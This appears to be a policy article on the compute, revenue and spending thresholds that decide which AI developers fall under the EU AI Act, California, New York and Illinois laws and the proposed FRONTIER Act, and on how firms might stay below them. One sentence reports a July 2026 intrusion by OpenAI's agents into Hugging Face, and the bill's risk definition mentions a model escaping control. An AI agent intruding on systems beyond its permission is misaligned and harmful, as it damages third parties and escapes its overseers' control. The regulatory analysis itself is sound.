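# Coverage thresholds for mandatory oversight of AI developers, and how firms avoid them

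## What a coverage threshold is and which ones exist

A coverage threshold is the measured level at which an AI developer, or one of its models, comes under a mandatory rule. The European Union adopted one in 2024 for the largest general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted their own, and bills and proposals before the US Congress contain others. Developers above a threshold must publish safety plans, report incidents, pay for audits or accept some other supervision, while those below it have lighter duties or none.

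Compulsory oversight needs a coverage threshold, although voluntary schemes can do without one because the firms that sign up identify themselves. A company needs to know before it trains or releases a model whether the law forbids it to do so, and a regulator that wants to fine the company has to prove to a court that the rule applied. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, shows how much coverage can matter. It forbids a "large frontier developer" to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and it makes each such developer pay a share of the regulator's costs.

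A written coverage test is even more important for an industry body that developers must join and that can discipline its members. The body can write new rules after a firm joins, so a firm close to the threshold has good reason to care whether it is covered.

### The two errors, and why laws use a proxy

A threshold can err by covering developers who pose little risk or by missing developers who pose much. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of the most powerful models, directs the responsible official to set numerical thresholds that cover developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and exclude "those whose activities do not". The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage,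 in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons assistance, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

If a threshold covers a firm whose model can do nothing dangerous, the firm still has to write and publish a safety framework, hire an auditor and register, and the regulator's staff spend time on it that they could have spent elsewhere. A dangerous developer that the threshold misses has no duty to show anyone its tests or report an accident. Raising the threshold on a given measure reduces the first error but increases the second, and only a measure that tracks risk more closely can reduce both. The FRONTIER Act would let the official raise its thresholds but not lower them, so the agency could exempt developers by regulation but would need Congress to cover any that the original thresholds missed.

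Legislators base coverage thresholds on an easily measured proxy for risk because finding out how much risk a model poses is most of the work that these laws require. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a sufficiently large developer has to assess whether each of its models has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. If this duty fell only on developers whose models did pose such a risk, nobody would know who had the duty until somebody, usually the developer, had done the assessment. The drawback of a proxy is that a developer can sometimes change the measured quantity without changing the risk.

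Lawmakers and companies have proposed five main quantities for the purpose, and the quantity on which a threshold is set is its trigger:

- Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP.
- Revenue is what the developer earns, usually together with its affiliates, the companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a controller with it.
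- Spending is what the developer lays out on building AI, whether or not it sells anything.
- Capability is what a model can do when evaluators test it, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon.
- Users are the people whom a developer's systems reach, for instance in an average month.

### Thresholds on the model and thresholds on the company

Compute and capability thresholds measure a single model, while thresholds for revenue, spending and, in most versions, number of users measure a company. The two kinds cover different firms. A rule based only on compute treats a university laboratory and a trillion-dollar company the same if they train equally large models. A supermarket chain could fall under a rule based only on revenue, even if it developed no AI.

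The US laws combine compute and revenue thresholds. In New York, any developer that trains a model above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer". It must publish a short report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A frontier developer whose revenue also exceeds $500 million is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish a safety framework, provide regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, file the disclosure statement and pay the fee. The Act's civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large frontier developers. A small company with a very large model therefore has duties in New York but does not face these penalties if it violates them.

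The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers of developers under the FRONTIER Act, each with the duties of the tiers below it and some of its own. Every frontier developer would have to publish reports on new models and disclose incidents. A "large" one would also need a framework, an annual audit and a registration. A "very large" one would also have to retain an independent verification organization, a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department, for continuing review. The emergency power to suspend a model would apply to every frontier developer.

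The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by compute, revenue and spending, and requires those it covers to assess their systems' capabilities. News coverage does not always make this clear. For example, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) said the Act would set obligations according to what a system can do.

In these debates, "threshold" can also mean how bad a harm must be before certain powers or duties apply. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated a draft bill in the autumn of 2026, critics attacked its "risk thresholds" of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. Zvi objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the software platform Hugging Face would have triggered none of those powers or duties. The complaint is serious, but it concerns what the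 law demands of the developers it covers, while a coverage threshold determines which developers those are.

### Existing and proposed tests

The three state laws are close copies of one another. California's SB 53 and New York's Act both define a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model) that took "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" to train. Both count the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Both also cover a developer that has started training and "intends to use" that much compute, even if the model is unfinished. National Law Review (2026) gives the same $500 million revenue test for Illinois, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* groups the state's SB 315 with the other two laws when it describes the 10^26 definition.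 *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high American compute thresholds to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure, has "high-impact capabilities" and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The presumption does not depend on revenue, and the developer may try to rebut it. The European Commission may also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

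Anthropic's proposed Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 combines the European compute threshold with a test of company size. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the framework would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by companies that earn more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

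The table gives the position on December 1, 2026. The company tests in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act count affiliates.

| Test | Model threshold | Company threshold | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" | Annual gross revenues "in excess of" $500 million in the preceding calendar year | Law since September 2025; in force since January 1, 2026 |
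| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same wording as California | Same test as California | Law; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in annual gross revenue in the preceding calendar year | Law since July 6, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute | None | Law since 2024; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |
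| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), large tier | More than 10^26 operations | Over 36 months: gross revenues "in excess of $50,000,000" and "not less than $1,000,000,000" in AI-related development expenditures | House bill, introduced July 23, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | More than 10^26 operations | Over 36 months: gross revenues "in excess of $5,000,000,000" and "not less than $10,000,000,000" in the same expenditures | Same bill |
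| Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year in AI research and development | Company proposal, June 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Probably 10^25 FLOP, as in the framework | Probably as in the framework | Discussion draft, leaked October 2026; not introduced |

The last row is an inference. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report, cites a company spokesperson as saying that the draft represents the proposals in the June framework. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, also takes its coverage figures from the framework rather than the draft. The draft may not match the framework exactly. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft a translation of the framework into legislative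 language, but said that it leaves out some of what the company wants and that parts of it will change. The changes he described concern state preemption, incident reporting and evaluators. He did not mention the coverage test.

Small differences in wording change which developers are covered. Suppose a company has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and spent $2 billion on AI in the past year, but has earned almost nothing because it has no product yet. It would be a frontier developer under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, but it would not count as a large one under any of them, because each sets a minimum for revenue. Anthropic's framework would cover it in full, because its spending alone would be enough.

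The result is the opposite for a developer with steadier finances. Suppose its largest model took 2 × 10^26 operations, and it earns $400 million a year from AI and spends $600 million a year developing it. It stays below the $500 million line in all three states and below both of Anthropic's figures. But over 36 months it takes in $1.2 billion and spends $1.8 billion, which puts it in the FRONTIER Act's large tier. A giant technology company whose best model took 6 × 10^25 operations would meet none of the American tests in the table except Anthropic's. The EU's presumption would apply to that model if the company offered it in Europe.

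Coverage also depends on when a law measures a developer. The state laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a frontier developer whose sales pass $500 million in March becomes large only the following January. The FRONTIER Act would recalculate on the first day of every month, and its look-back period, the past time over which it measures a quantity, is three years instead of one.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill appears to contain a drafting error in its definition of an affiliate. The state laws define an affiliate by control exercised "directly or indirectly", but the House bill defines it by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that a parent company owns directly. Congress presumably did not intend that, and a court might well interpret the phrase more broadly, but the size tests depend on the definition.

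New York also exempts outright the state's Empire AI research consortium, as well as accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. This addresses part of the first coverage error by naming a class of developers, without changing the numerical thresholds.

### What Congress has done

No federal coverage test has become law. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. According to a summary from Trahan's office, the draft had a single test for large frontier developers, $500 million in revenue, like the states' tests. Obernolte introduced the separate bill seven weeks later with two tiers, each combining revenue and spending. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte said in September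 that he hoped for a hearing in November.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers on November 3. Politico then reported that Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The reported changes would preempt only state laws that are less strict, widen incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. They would not change the coverage thresholds. That same month, three other House members, from both parties, released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act.

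Bills that have not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a forecast by the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that the new majorities will press for rules on frontier models but calls the scope and timing uncertain because Republicans still hold the White House. For now, the thresholds that bind developers in the United States are those in state law.

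### Direct duties, and no body to join

All the laws in the table impose duties directly on developers, as would the proposals. None creates an organization that developers must join. New York's supervisor is an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. In Illinois, developers report to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The FRONTIER Act's verification organizations are private, but developers would be their clients, not their members.

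Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require every developer of a system trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a Department of Energy testing program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The government would run the program and write its rules. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering an AI watchdog modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body to which nearly every American securities broker that deals with the public must belong. Whether a firm must join FINRA depends on the business it does, not its size, so FINRA's rule provides no numerical threshold to copy for AI.

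The closest legal model for compulsory membership is the registration rule in New York and Illinois. Both states bar large frontier developers from operating a frontier model without a current filing and the required payment. A legislature could replace the filing with membership and the payment with dues, and keep the thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue.

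## Counting training compute

Developers have to estimate their training compute to compare it with the thresholds of 10^26 operations in the state laws and 10^25 in the EU's AI Act. They can base the estimate on the model's design or on the machines that trained it, but either way they must decide which computations to count. Building a large model involves trial runs, machine-written training data, helper models and months of later adjustment. Two honest developers with identical records could therefore report figures on opposite sides of a threshold.

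### Estimating from the model's design

A language model contains a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. In training it processes text that software has split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training program repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token a little better. The standard estimate of the work is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more, which makes six.

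Suppose a model has 405 billion parameters and trains on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and less than half the American threshold.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the same formula, with P in place of N. An annex works through eight unnamed models, two of which show that a model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The other has only 600 million parameters but took more compute, about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

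The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, so its N should be the number of parameters active on a given token. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, and is trained on 20 trillion tokens. The active count gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the European threshold. Using the full trillion by mistake would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and wrongly suggest that the American laws applied.

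The European Commission offers the short formula only for dense models. Its general rule multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. This also means counting only active parameters, since idle experts perform no operations.

### Estimating from the hardware

The other method multiplies four quantities: the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and their utilization, meaning the share of that peak they actually achieved. Utilization is always well short of 100% because chips wait for data and for one another. If 20,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second run for 90 days at 40% utilization, the total is

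20,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

At 30% utilization the same chips would perform 4.7 × 10^25 operations in that time, and at 50% they would perform 7.8 × 10^25. At 40% they would need about 145 days to reach the American threshold. A developer can measure its own utilization, but an outsider usually has to guess. The European Commission had to guess for one of its examples, a model whose documentation gave 370,000 hours of use on H100 chips. It assumed 50% utilization and arrived at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

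Chips work faster with less precise numbers, but the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Switching to a less precise format therefore saves a developer time and money without lowering the operation count. California's law also counts integer operations, which the EU's threshold does not mention. This difference would matter if developers began to train large models with integer arithmetic.

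The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports, as long as the developer documents its assumptions. A developer could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, just over the European threshold. The margin matters little for a rule aimed at models many times larger than the threshold, but it makes the count a weak basis for penalizing a developer that reports a figure slightly below the threshold.

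### What goes into the total

Deciding what to count is harder than doing the arithmetic. *California SB 53* (2025) counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" along with the original training run.

The European Commission's guidelines are far more detailed. They are not legally binding but will guide enforcement, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the underlying rules. Its website dates the guidelines to July 18, 2025, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two later dates, April 28 and July 18, 2026, for guidelines on the same subject. The later dates may be errors, or the Commission may have revised the text.

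*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) takes a third approach, proposing seven principles for any law that uses such thresholds. Its starting point is that a developer should count everything it spends on developing a model, whether or not the finished model needed it.

**Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.** Fine-tuning is further training on narrower material. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. All three approaches count the compute used for both. Generating the attempts can take a great deal of compute, and none of the three addresses this explicitly. The Commission's general rule, to count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", seems to include it.

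The scoring often depends on a second model, called a reward model, and the European Commission does not count the compute used to train it. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, considers this kind of omission serious. In an article written with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, it says that a laboratory might generate millions of responses to build a reward model, and that the quality of the scoring directly affects what the main model learns.

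**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. The European Commission counts the compute that produced such data if the data are private, including whatever the developer threw away. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it counts all 100. The amounts can be large: for Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch AI calls an extreme case, generating synthetic data took the equivalent of about 25% of the pre-training budget. (Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text.)

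The Commission does not count the compute behind synthetic data that anyone can download, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. Read literally, this rule would let a developer exclude the compute used to generate its own synthetic data by publishing the data. Casper and colleagues also exempt free public resources, but they suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, and a developer could argue that generating data is not training.

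**Failed runs.** Developers abandon some training runs and train several versions of a model to pick the best. Casper and colleagues would count the compute for all of these runs. The European Commission excludes compute that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research, and this would exclude most abandoned runs. The treatment is less clear when a developer trains five full versions and releases the strongest. The Commission counts all 100 samples when a developer keeps the best ten, because the developer needed all 100 to find them, and the same reasoning could apply to the four rejected versions. SB 53 applies its test to "a foundation model", which suggests that each version has its own total.

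**Safety work.** If compute used for testing counted toward a threshold, a developer close to it would have a reason to test less. The European Commission excludes compute used for evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Casper and colleagues would exclude only compute used for work whose sole purpose is to reduce risks to society, and would require the developer to justify each exclusion in an itemized report that an auditor can check. Their version is stricter because companies can present work that improves a model as safety work.

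**Continual training.** Some developers keep training a model after release. Under SB 53 each material modification adds to the total, so a model can become a frontier model without any single large run. If the original run took 9 × 10^25 operations and the developer adds 3 × 10^24 a month, the total passes 10^26 in the fourth month. A developer can't reset the count in Europe by calling the updated model a new one, because the European Commission includes the compute behind any existing weights that a model starts from. (Weights are parameters, and make up nearly all of what a developer copies when it builds on an earlier model.)

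Coverage is harder to predict when one company builds on another's model. SB 53 counts the original run toward the model's total, but it defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required compute. A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model probably does not meet that definition. In the EU, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For the 405-billion-parameter example, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

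| Activity | State of California, SB 53 | European Commission, July 2025 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Making private synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counts, with discarded samples | Counts |
| Training reward models | Not mentioned | Does not count | Counts, under the general principle |
| Abandoned runs | Not mentioned | Mostly does not count | Counts |
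| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs train another | Not mentioned | Does not count | Counts |
| Evaluations and safety tests | Not mentioned | Does not count | Counts unless the only aim is to reduce risk |
| Another company's open model as a starting point | Counts toward the model, probably not toward the developer | Counts | Does not count |

These differences can decide whether a law applies. A hypothetical project might spend 7 × 10^25 operations on pre-training, 1 × 10^25 on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, 1.5 × 10^25 on private synthetic data, 2 × 10^25 on an abandoned run and 0.5 × 10^25 on reward models. The activities that SB 53 names add up to 8 × 10^25. The Commission's method gives 9.5 × 10^25, and the whole-project method gives 1.2 × 10^26. The developer would be covered if California counted compute as Casper and colleagues propose, but it can make a good case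 that it is not covered under the current statute's wording.

In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by large AI companies, recommended counting only the training run that leads to the final model, and excluding discarded branches and recomputation (calculating results a second time to save memory). Casper and colleagues object that this would let developers move much of a project into exempt activities. The Commission sided with the Forum on recomputation and, mostly, on abandoned work. A narrow count like this is easier to calculate and check, which helps a regulator with few engineers, but it also gives developers more ways to keep compute out of the count.

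### The case for compute

The usual defense of compute thresholds is that other measures come too late or are harder to check. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that compute and cost track capabilities and risks, and that both "can be measured early in the AI lifecycle" (quoted by Casper and colleagues). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study that Heim and three other researchers wrote for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the fullest version of the argument.

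The strongest argument for counting training compute is that developers know roughly how much a model will take before a large run, because they have to reserve chips and money in advance. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would normally be sure of crossing a threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins. Nobody can test the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet, and a developer without a product may have no revenue to measure. The AI Act relies on this early knowledge when it requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and SB 53 relies on it to cover unfinished models.

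There is good evidence that more compute improves models' general performance. Erben and colleagues reproduce an Epoch AI analysis of 231 language models in which models from larger training runs predicted text better. But they caution that compute only weakly predicts average performance over many tasks, and does not reliably predict performance on any single one. This matters for safety laws, which are concerned with a few specific abilities, such as helping to make a weapon.

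Compute also costs money, so a high threshold exempts small firms without having to define them. With the chips in the earlier example, 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the counted compute alone would cost roughly $140 million. Few university laboratories or young companies could spend that much on one model. The exemption becomes less reliable as the price per operation falls.

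### How well compute tracks capability

Critics of compute thresholds accept most of this but deny that the count measures what the laws are meant to address. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes the computer scientist Sara Hooker as arguing that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that risk does not consistently rise with compute. Evidence since she made that argument supports her on stability, for three reasons that each affect a threshold differently.

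Training methods keep improving, so the compute needed for a given level of capability falls. If it halved every year, for example, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take 5 × 10^25 in two years, and a developer could then build an equally capable model without counting as a frontier developer in any American state. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this but add that the industry has tended to use such gains to train larger models, so the most capable models have remained among those trained with the most compute.

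Whether falling compute requirements undermine a threshold depends on what the law is for. If it exists to monitor the few most advanced developers, the threshold can stay where it is or even rise. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If the law exists to control a particular danger, such as competent help with a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as training methods improve, because the same help is just as dangerous from a model trained with less compute. The danger may decrease for other reasons, for instance if defenses improve. California chose the first purpose. In SB 53's findings, the legislature says it does not want to burden smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledges that their models may pose catastrophic risk in the future and require another law.

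A second weakness is that some operations add much more capability than others. The clearest cases come from reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems at length. It is a form of post-training based largely on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch thinks the extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o.

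That comparison depends on guesses about OpenAI's methods, and part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when it answered. The figures for DeepSeek's R1-Zero are more reliable because DeepSeek published more about its training. R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. A developer whose base model took 8 × 10^24 operations could add a fifth more compute for reasoning training and finish at 9.6 × 10^24, with a far more capable model that is still below the EU's threshold.

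This problem may partly shrink. Epoch reports that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. SB 53 and the EU guidelines both count reinforcement learning, so more models will cross the thresholds as its share of training compute grows. But if each operation of reinforcement learning continues to improve a model more than an operation of pre-training does, a developer could still match today's covered models with less total compute.

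The third weakness is harder to fix because it concerns the compute a model uses to answer questions, which no training count can include. A model can produce better answers by reasoning at greater length, or by making many attempts and selecting the best. The 405-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^11 operations to generate a token, roughly two for each parameter. Whether a question takes 1,000 tokens or ten million, the training total stays at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Even ten million tokens take only about a five-millionth of that total, so the compute used on a single hard question can grow greatly before it approaches the amount used in training.

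Ansari suggests that a capability which needs 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the system uses more compute to answer. These figures are hypothetical, and the user has to pay for the extra compute with every query. Still, the EU threshold, President Biden's revoked executive order and SB 53 all ignore compute used after training. They also leave out gains from tools. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's o3 scored significantly higher when it could use tools, and that Claude Code made Anthropic's models much better at programming, without additional training, by giving them access to software and files.

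These findings weaken the case for using compute to measure danger more than the case for using it to find developers worth examining. Most people in the debate now accept some version of this distinction. Ansari rejects the claim that training compute determines capability for the most advanced models, but would still use thresholds as a first screen. Matteo Pistillo and co-authors, who are more sympathetic to thresholds, want capability tests and monitoring after release to accompany them, according to the same paper. The Epoch article takes much the same view, and predicts that the most capable models will keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute.

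A screen has to catch most of the models it is meant for, however, and this one is most likely to miss the efficient, heavily post-trained models that the critics describe. The Commission can still bring such models under the AI Act's rules by designating them. SB 53 includes no similar power, so a California developer whose model takes 9 × 10^25 operations to train has no duties under the law, however dangerous the model turns out to be.

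### What outsiders can check

When a developer publishes a model's active parameter count and number of training tokens, anyone can quickly make a first estimate of its training compute, though the estimate may leave out synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Developers of closed models, which they offer as a service without releasing the weights, often publish neither number. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only company with reasoning models that had given detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. Epoch AI calls its own compute estimates for o3 speculative. Knowing the size of a company's data center helps only a little, because an outsider must also guess how many chips worked on one model, for how long and at what utilization.

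A regulator that can demand records is much better able to check a developer's compute figures. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both the design-based and the hardware-based estimate, since it is harder to falsify two independent calculations consistently than one. They also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. This check would produce false alarms, because a developer with a more efficient method looks the same from outside as one that has underreported.

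California does not require developers to publish the training compute that determines whether the law covers them. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a report with the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A developer that considers itself below the threshold has no report to publish. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer.

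## Measuring a developer by revenue and spending

A regulator that measures the company instead of the model doesn't have to decide which training runs, discarded samples and helper models count toward which total. Money spent on an abandoned run still counts as AI spending. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, defines frontier AI by what systems can do, but notes that lawmakers more often use compute, revenue or expenditure. These proxies are imperfect, but they are easier to administer, and companies can better predict whether a rule will apply to them. However, revenue and spending are less closely tied to any particular model.

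### The case for regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest argument for company-level triggers. They want a law on the most advanced AI to apply to a few large developers, which they put at five to ten in the United States, and to address everything those companies do with AI.

Their main reason is that some serious risks do not come from any one model. A developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for instance if one is a capable autonomous agent and the other, much weaker, has non-public knowledge about making biological weapons. A system may also consist of hundreds of small models working in parallel, none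 of which took enough compute to reach a threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare medicines with financial services. What a manufacturer does after shipping a drug usually doesn't make that drug riskier, so regulators can concentrate on the product. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so American financial regulation focuses largely on the institution. They think widely used AI systems are more like financial products, because the developer has to keep monitoring them and defending them against new attacks.

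Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect company traits to change more slowly than models do. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, relied on a threshold of 10^26 training operations. That month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan say SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it. A threshold based on total spending would have covered OpenAI even if no one had foreseen the new training method behind o1-mini.

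Their illustrative test covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. "Covered" work means developing general-purpose models with the express or foreseeable aim of matching or surpassing typical human reasoning. They say lawmakers could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine several tests.

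The clause about plans would cover a fast-growing company before it had spent the money. A company could budget $990 million to stay out, but if it then overspent, the clause about actual spending would cover it the next January. Understating its plans would therefore delay coverage by a year at most.

The examples of stolen algorithms and saboteurs show that a developer's duties should extend beyond its largest model, but a statute can do this without choosing developers by spending. It can use one model's training compute to identify a company, then regulate that company's security, governance and smaller models too. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this as a sensible intermediate step, and the state laws already do some of it. o1-mini is better evidence for a spending trigger, because a developer might reach the frontier with models that all stay below the compute threshold.

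### Small dangerous developers and large harmless ones

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, advises against generic company-level thresholds because small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, as DeepSeek did in China. A test of company size may also cover huge firms in other industries that are only exploring AI. Commenting on a draft in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) also preferred compute, combined with other measures. They argued that a good proxy should track risk and be hard to circumvent, and that compute does reasonably well on both.

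The second objection applies mainly to measures that ignore what a company does, such as head count or total sales. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test mostly avoids this problem, because a supermarket chain with a small AI team would spend far less than $1 billion on general-purpose models. Any company test that applies only to firms that have also trained a very large model mostly avoids it too.

The first objection is harder to answer. A developer could spend $900 million a year and stay below the $1 billion threshold. That is enough to rent the chips for six training runs of 10^26 operations, at about $140 million each. In practice, salaries and experiments would use much of that budget, but the developer could still train at least one model of the size that American laws treat as frontier.

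Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous capabilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no "very good answer" for regulating those. They reply that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks and need rules of their own. That seems right, but it limits spending triggers to laws meant to supervise those companies. A law meant to stop any developer from releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons would need a different trigger.

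### What counts as AI spending

A spending threshold also needs a definition of spending. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts amounts "attributable to artificial intelligence development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". It counts them when the company pays or incurs them, "without regard to whether such amounts are expensed, capitalized, deducted, or amortized".

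The second phrase matters because accountants often spread the cost of equipment over the years of its use. Suppose a developer buys $1.2 billion of chips solely for training, and its accounts spread the cost evenly over five years. The accounts would show $240 million a year, or $720 million over the bill's three-year period. Under the bill's definition, the full $1.2 billion counts at once, which puts the developer above the $1 billion spending threshold for the large tier.

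Deciding what is "attributable" to development is harder. The bill's list leaves out the cost of running a finished model for customers, and developers can use the same chips for development and for serving customers. If a company's data centers cost $3 billion over three years and 30% of that was for development, it counts $900 million and stays below the threshold. At 35%, it counts $1.05 billion and exceeds it. A regulator would have to check the split against records of what the chips were doing, because the company would have an incentive to report the lower share. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize compute thresholds for encouraging this kind of gaming and auditing. Their own test would also need audits, but accountants have far more experience dividing costs between activities than counting operations.

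A cloud provider might invest in a laboratory by giving it chip time instead of cash. The laboratory would then pay little or nothing for the compute, and the provider's costs would not count toward the laboratory's total unless the provider was an affiliate. The definition includes no rule for valuing compute provided this way.

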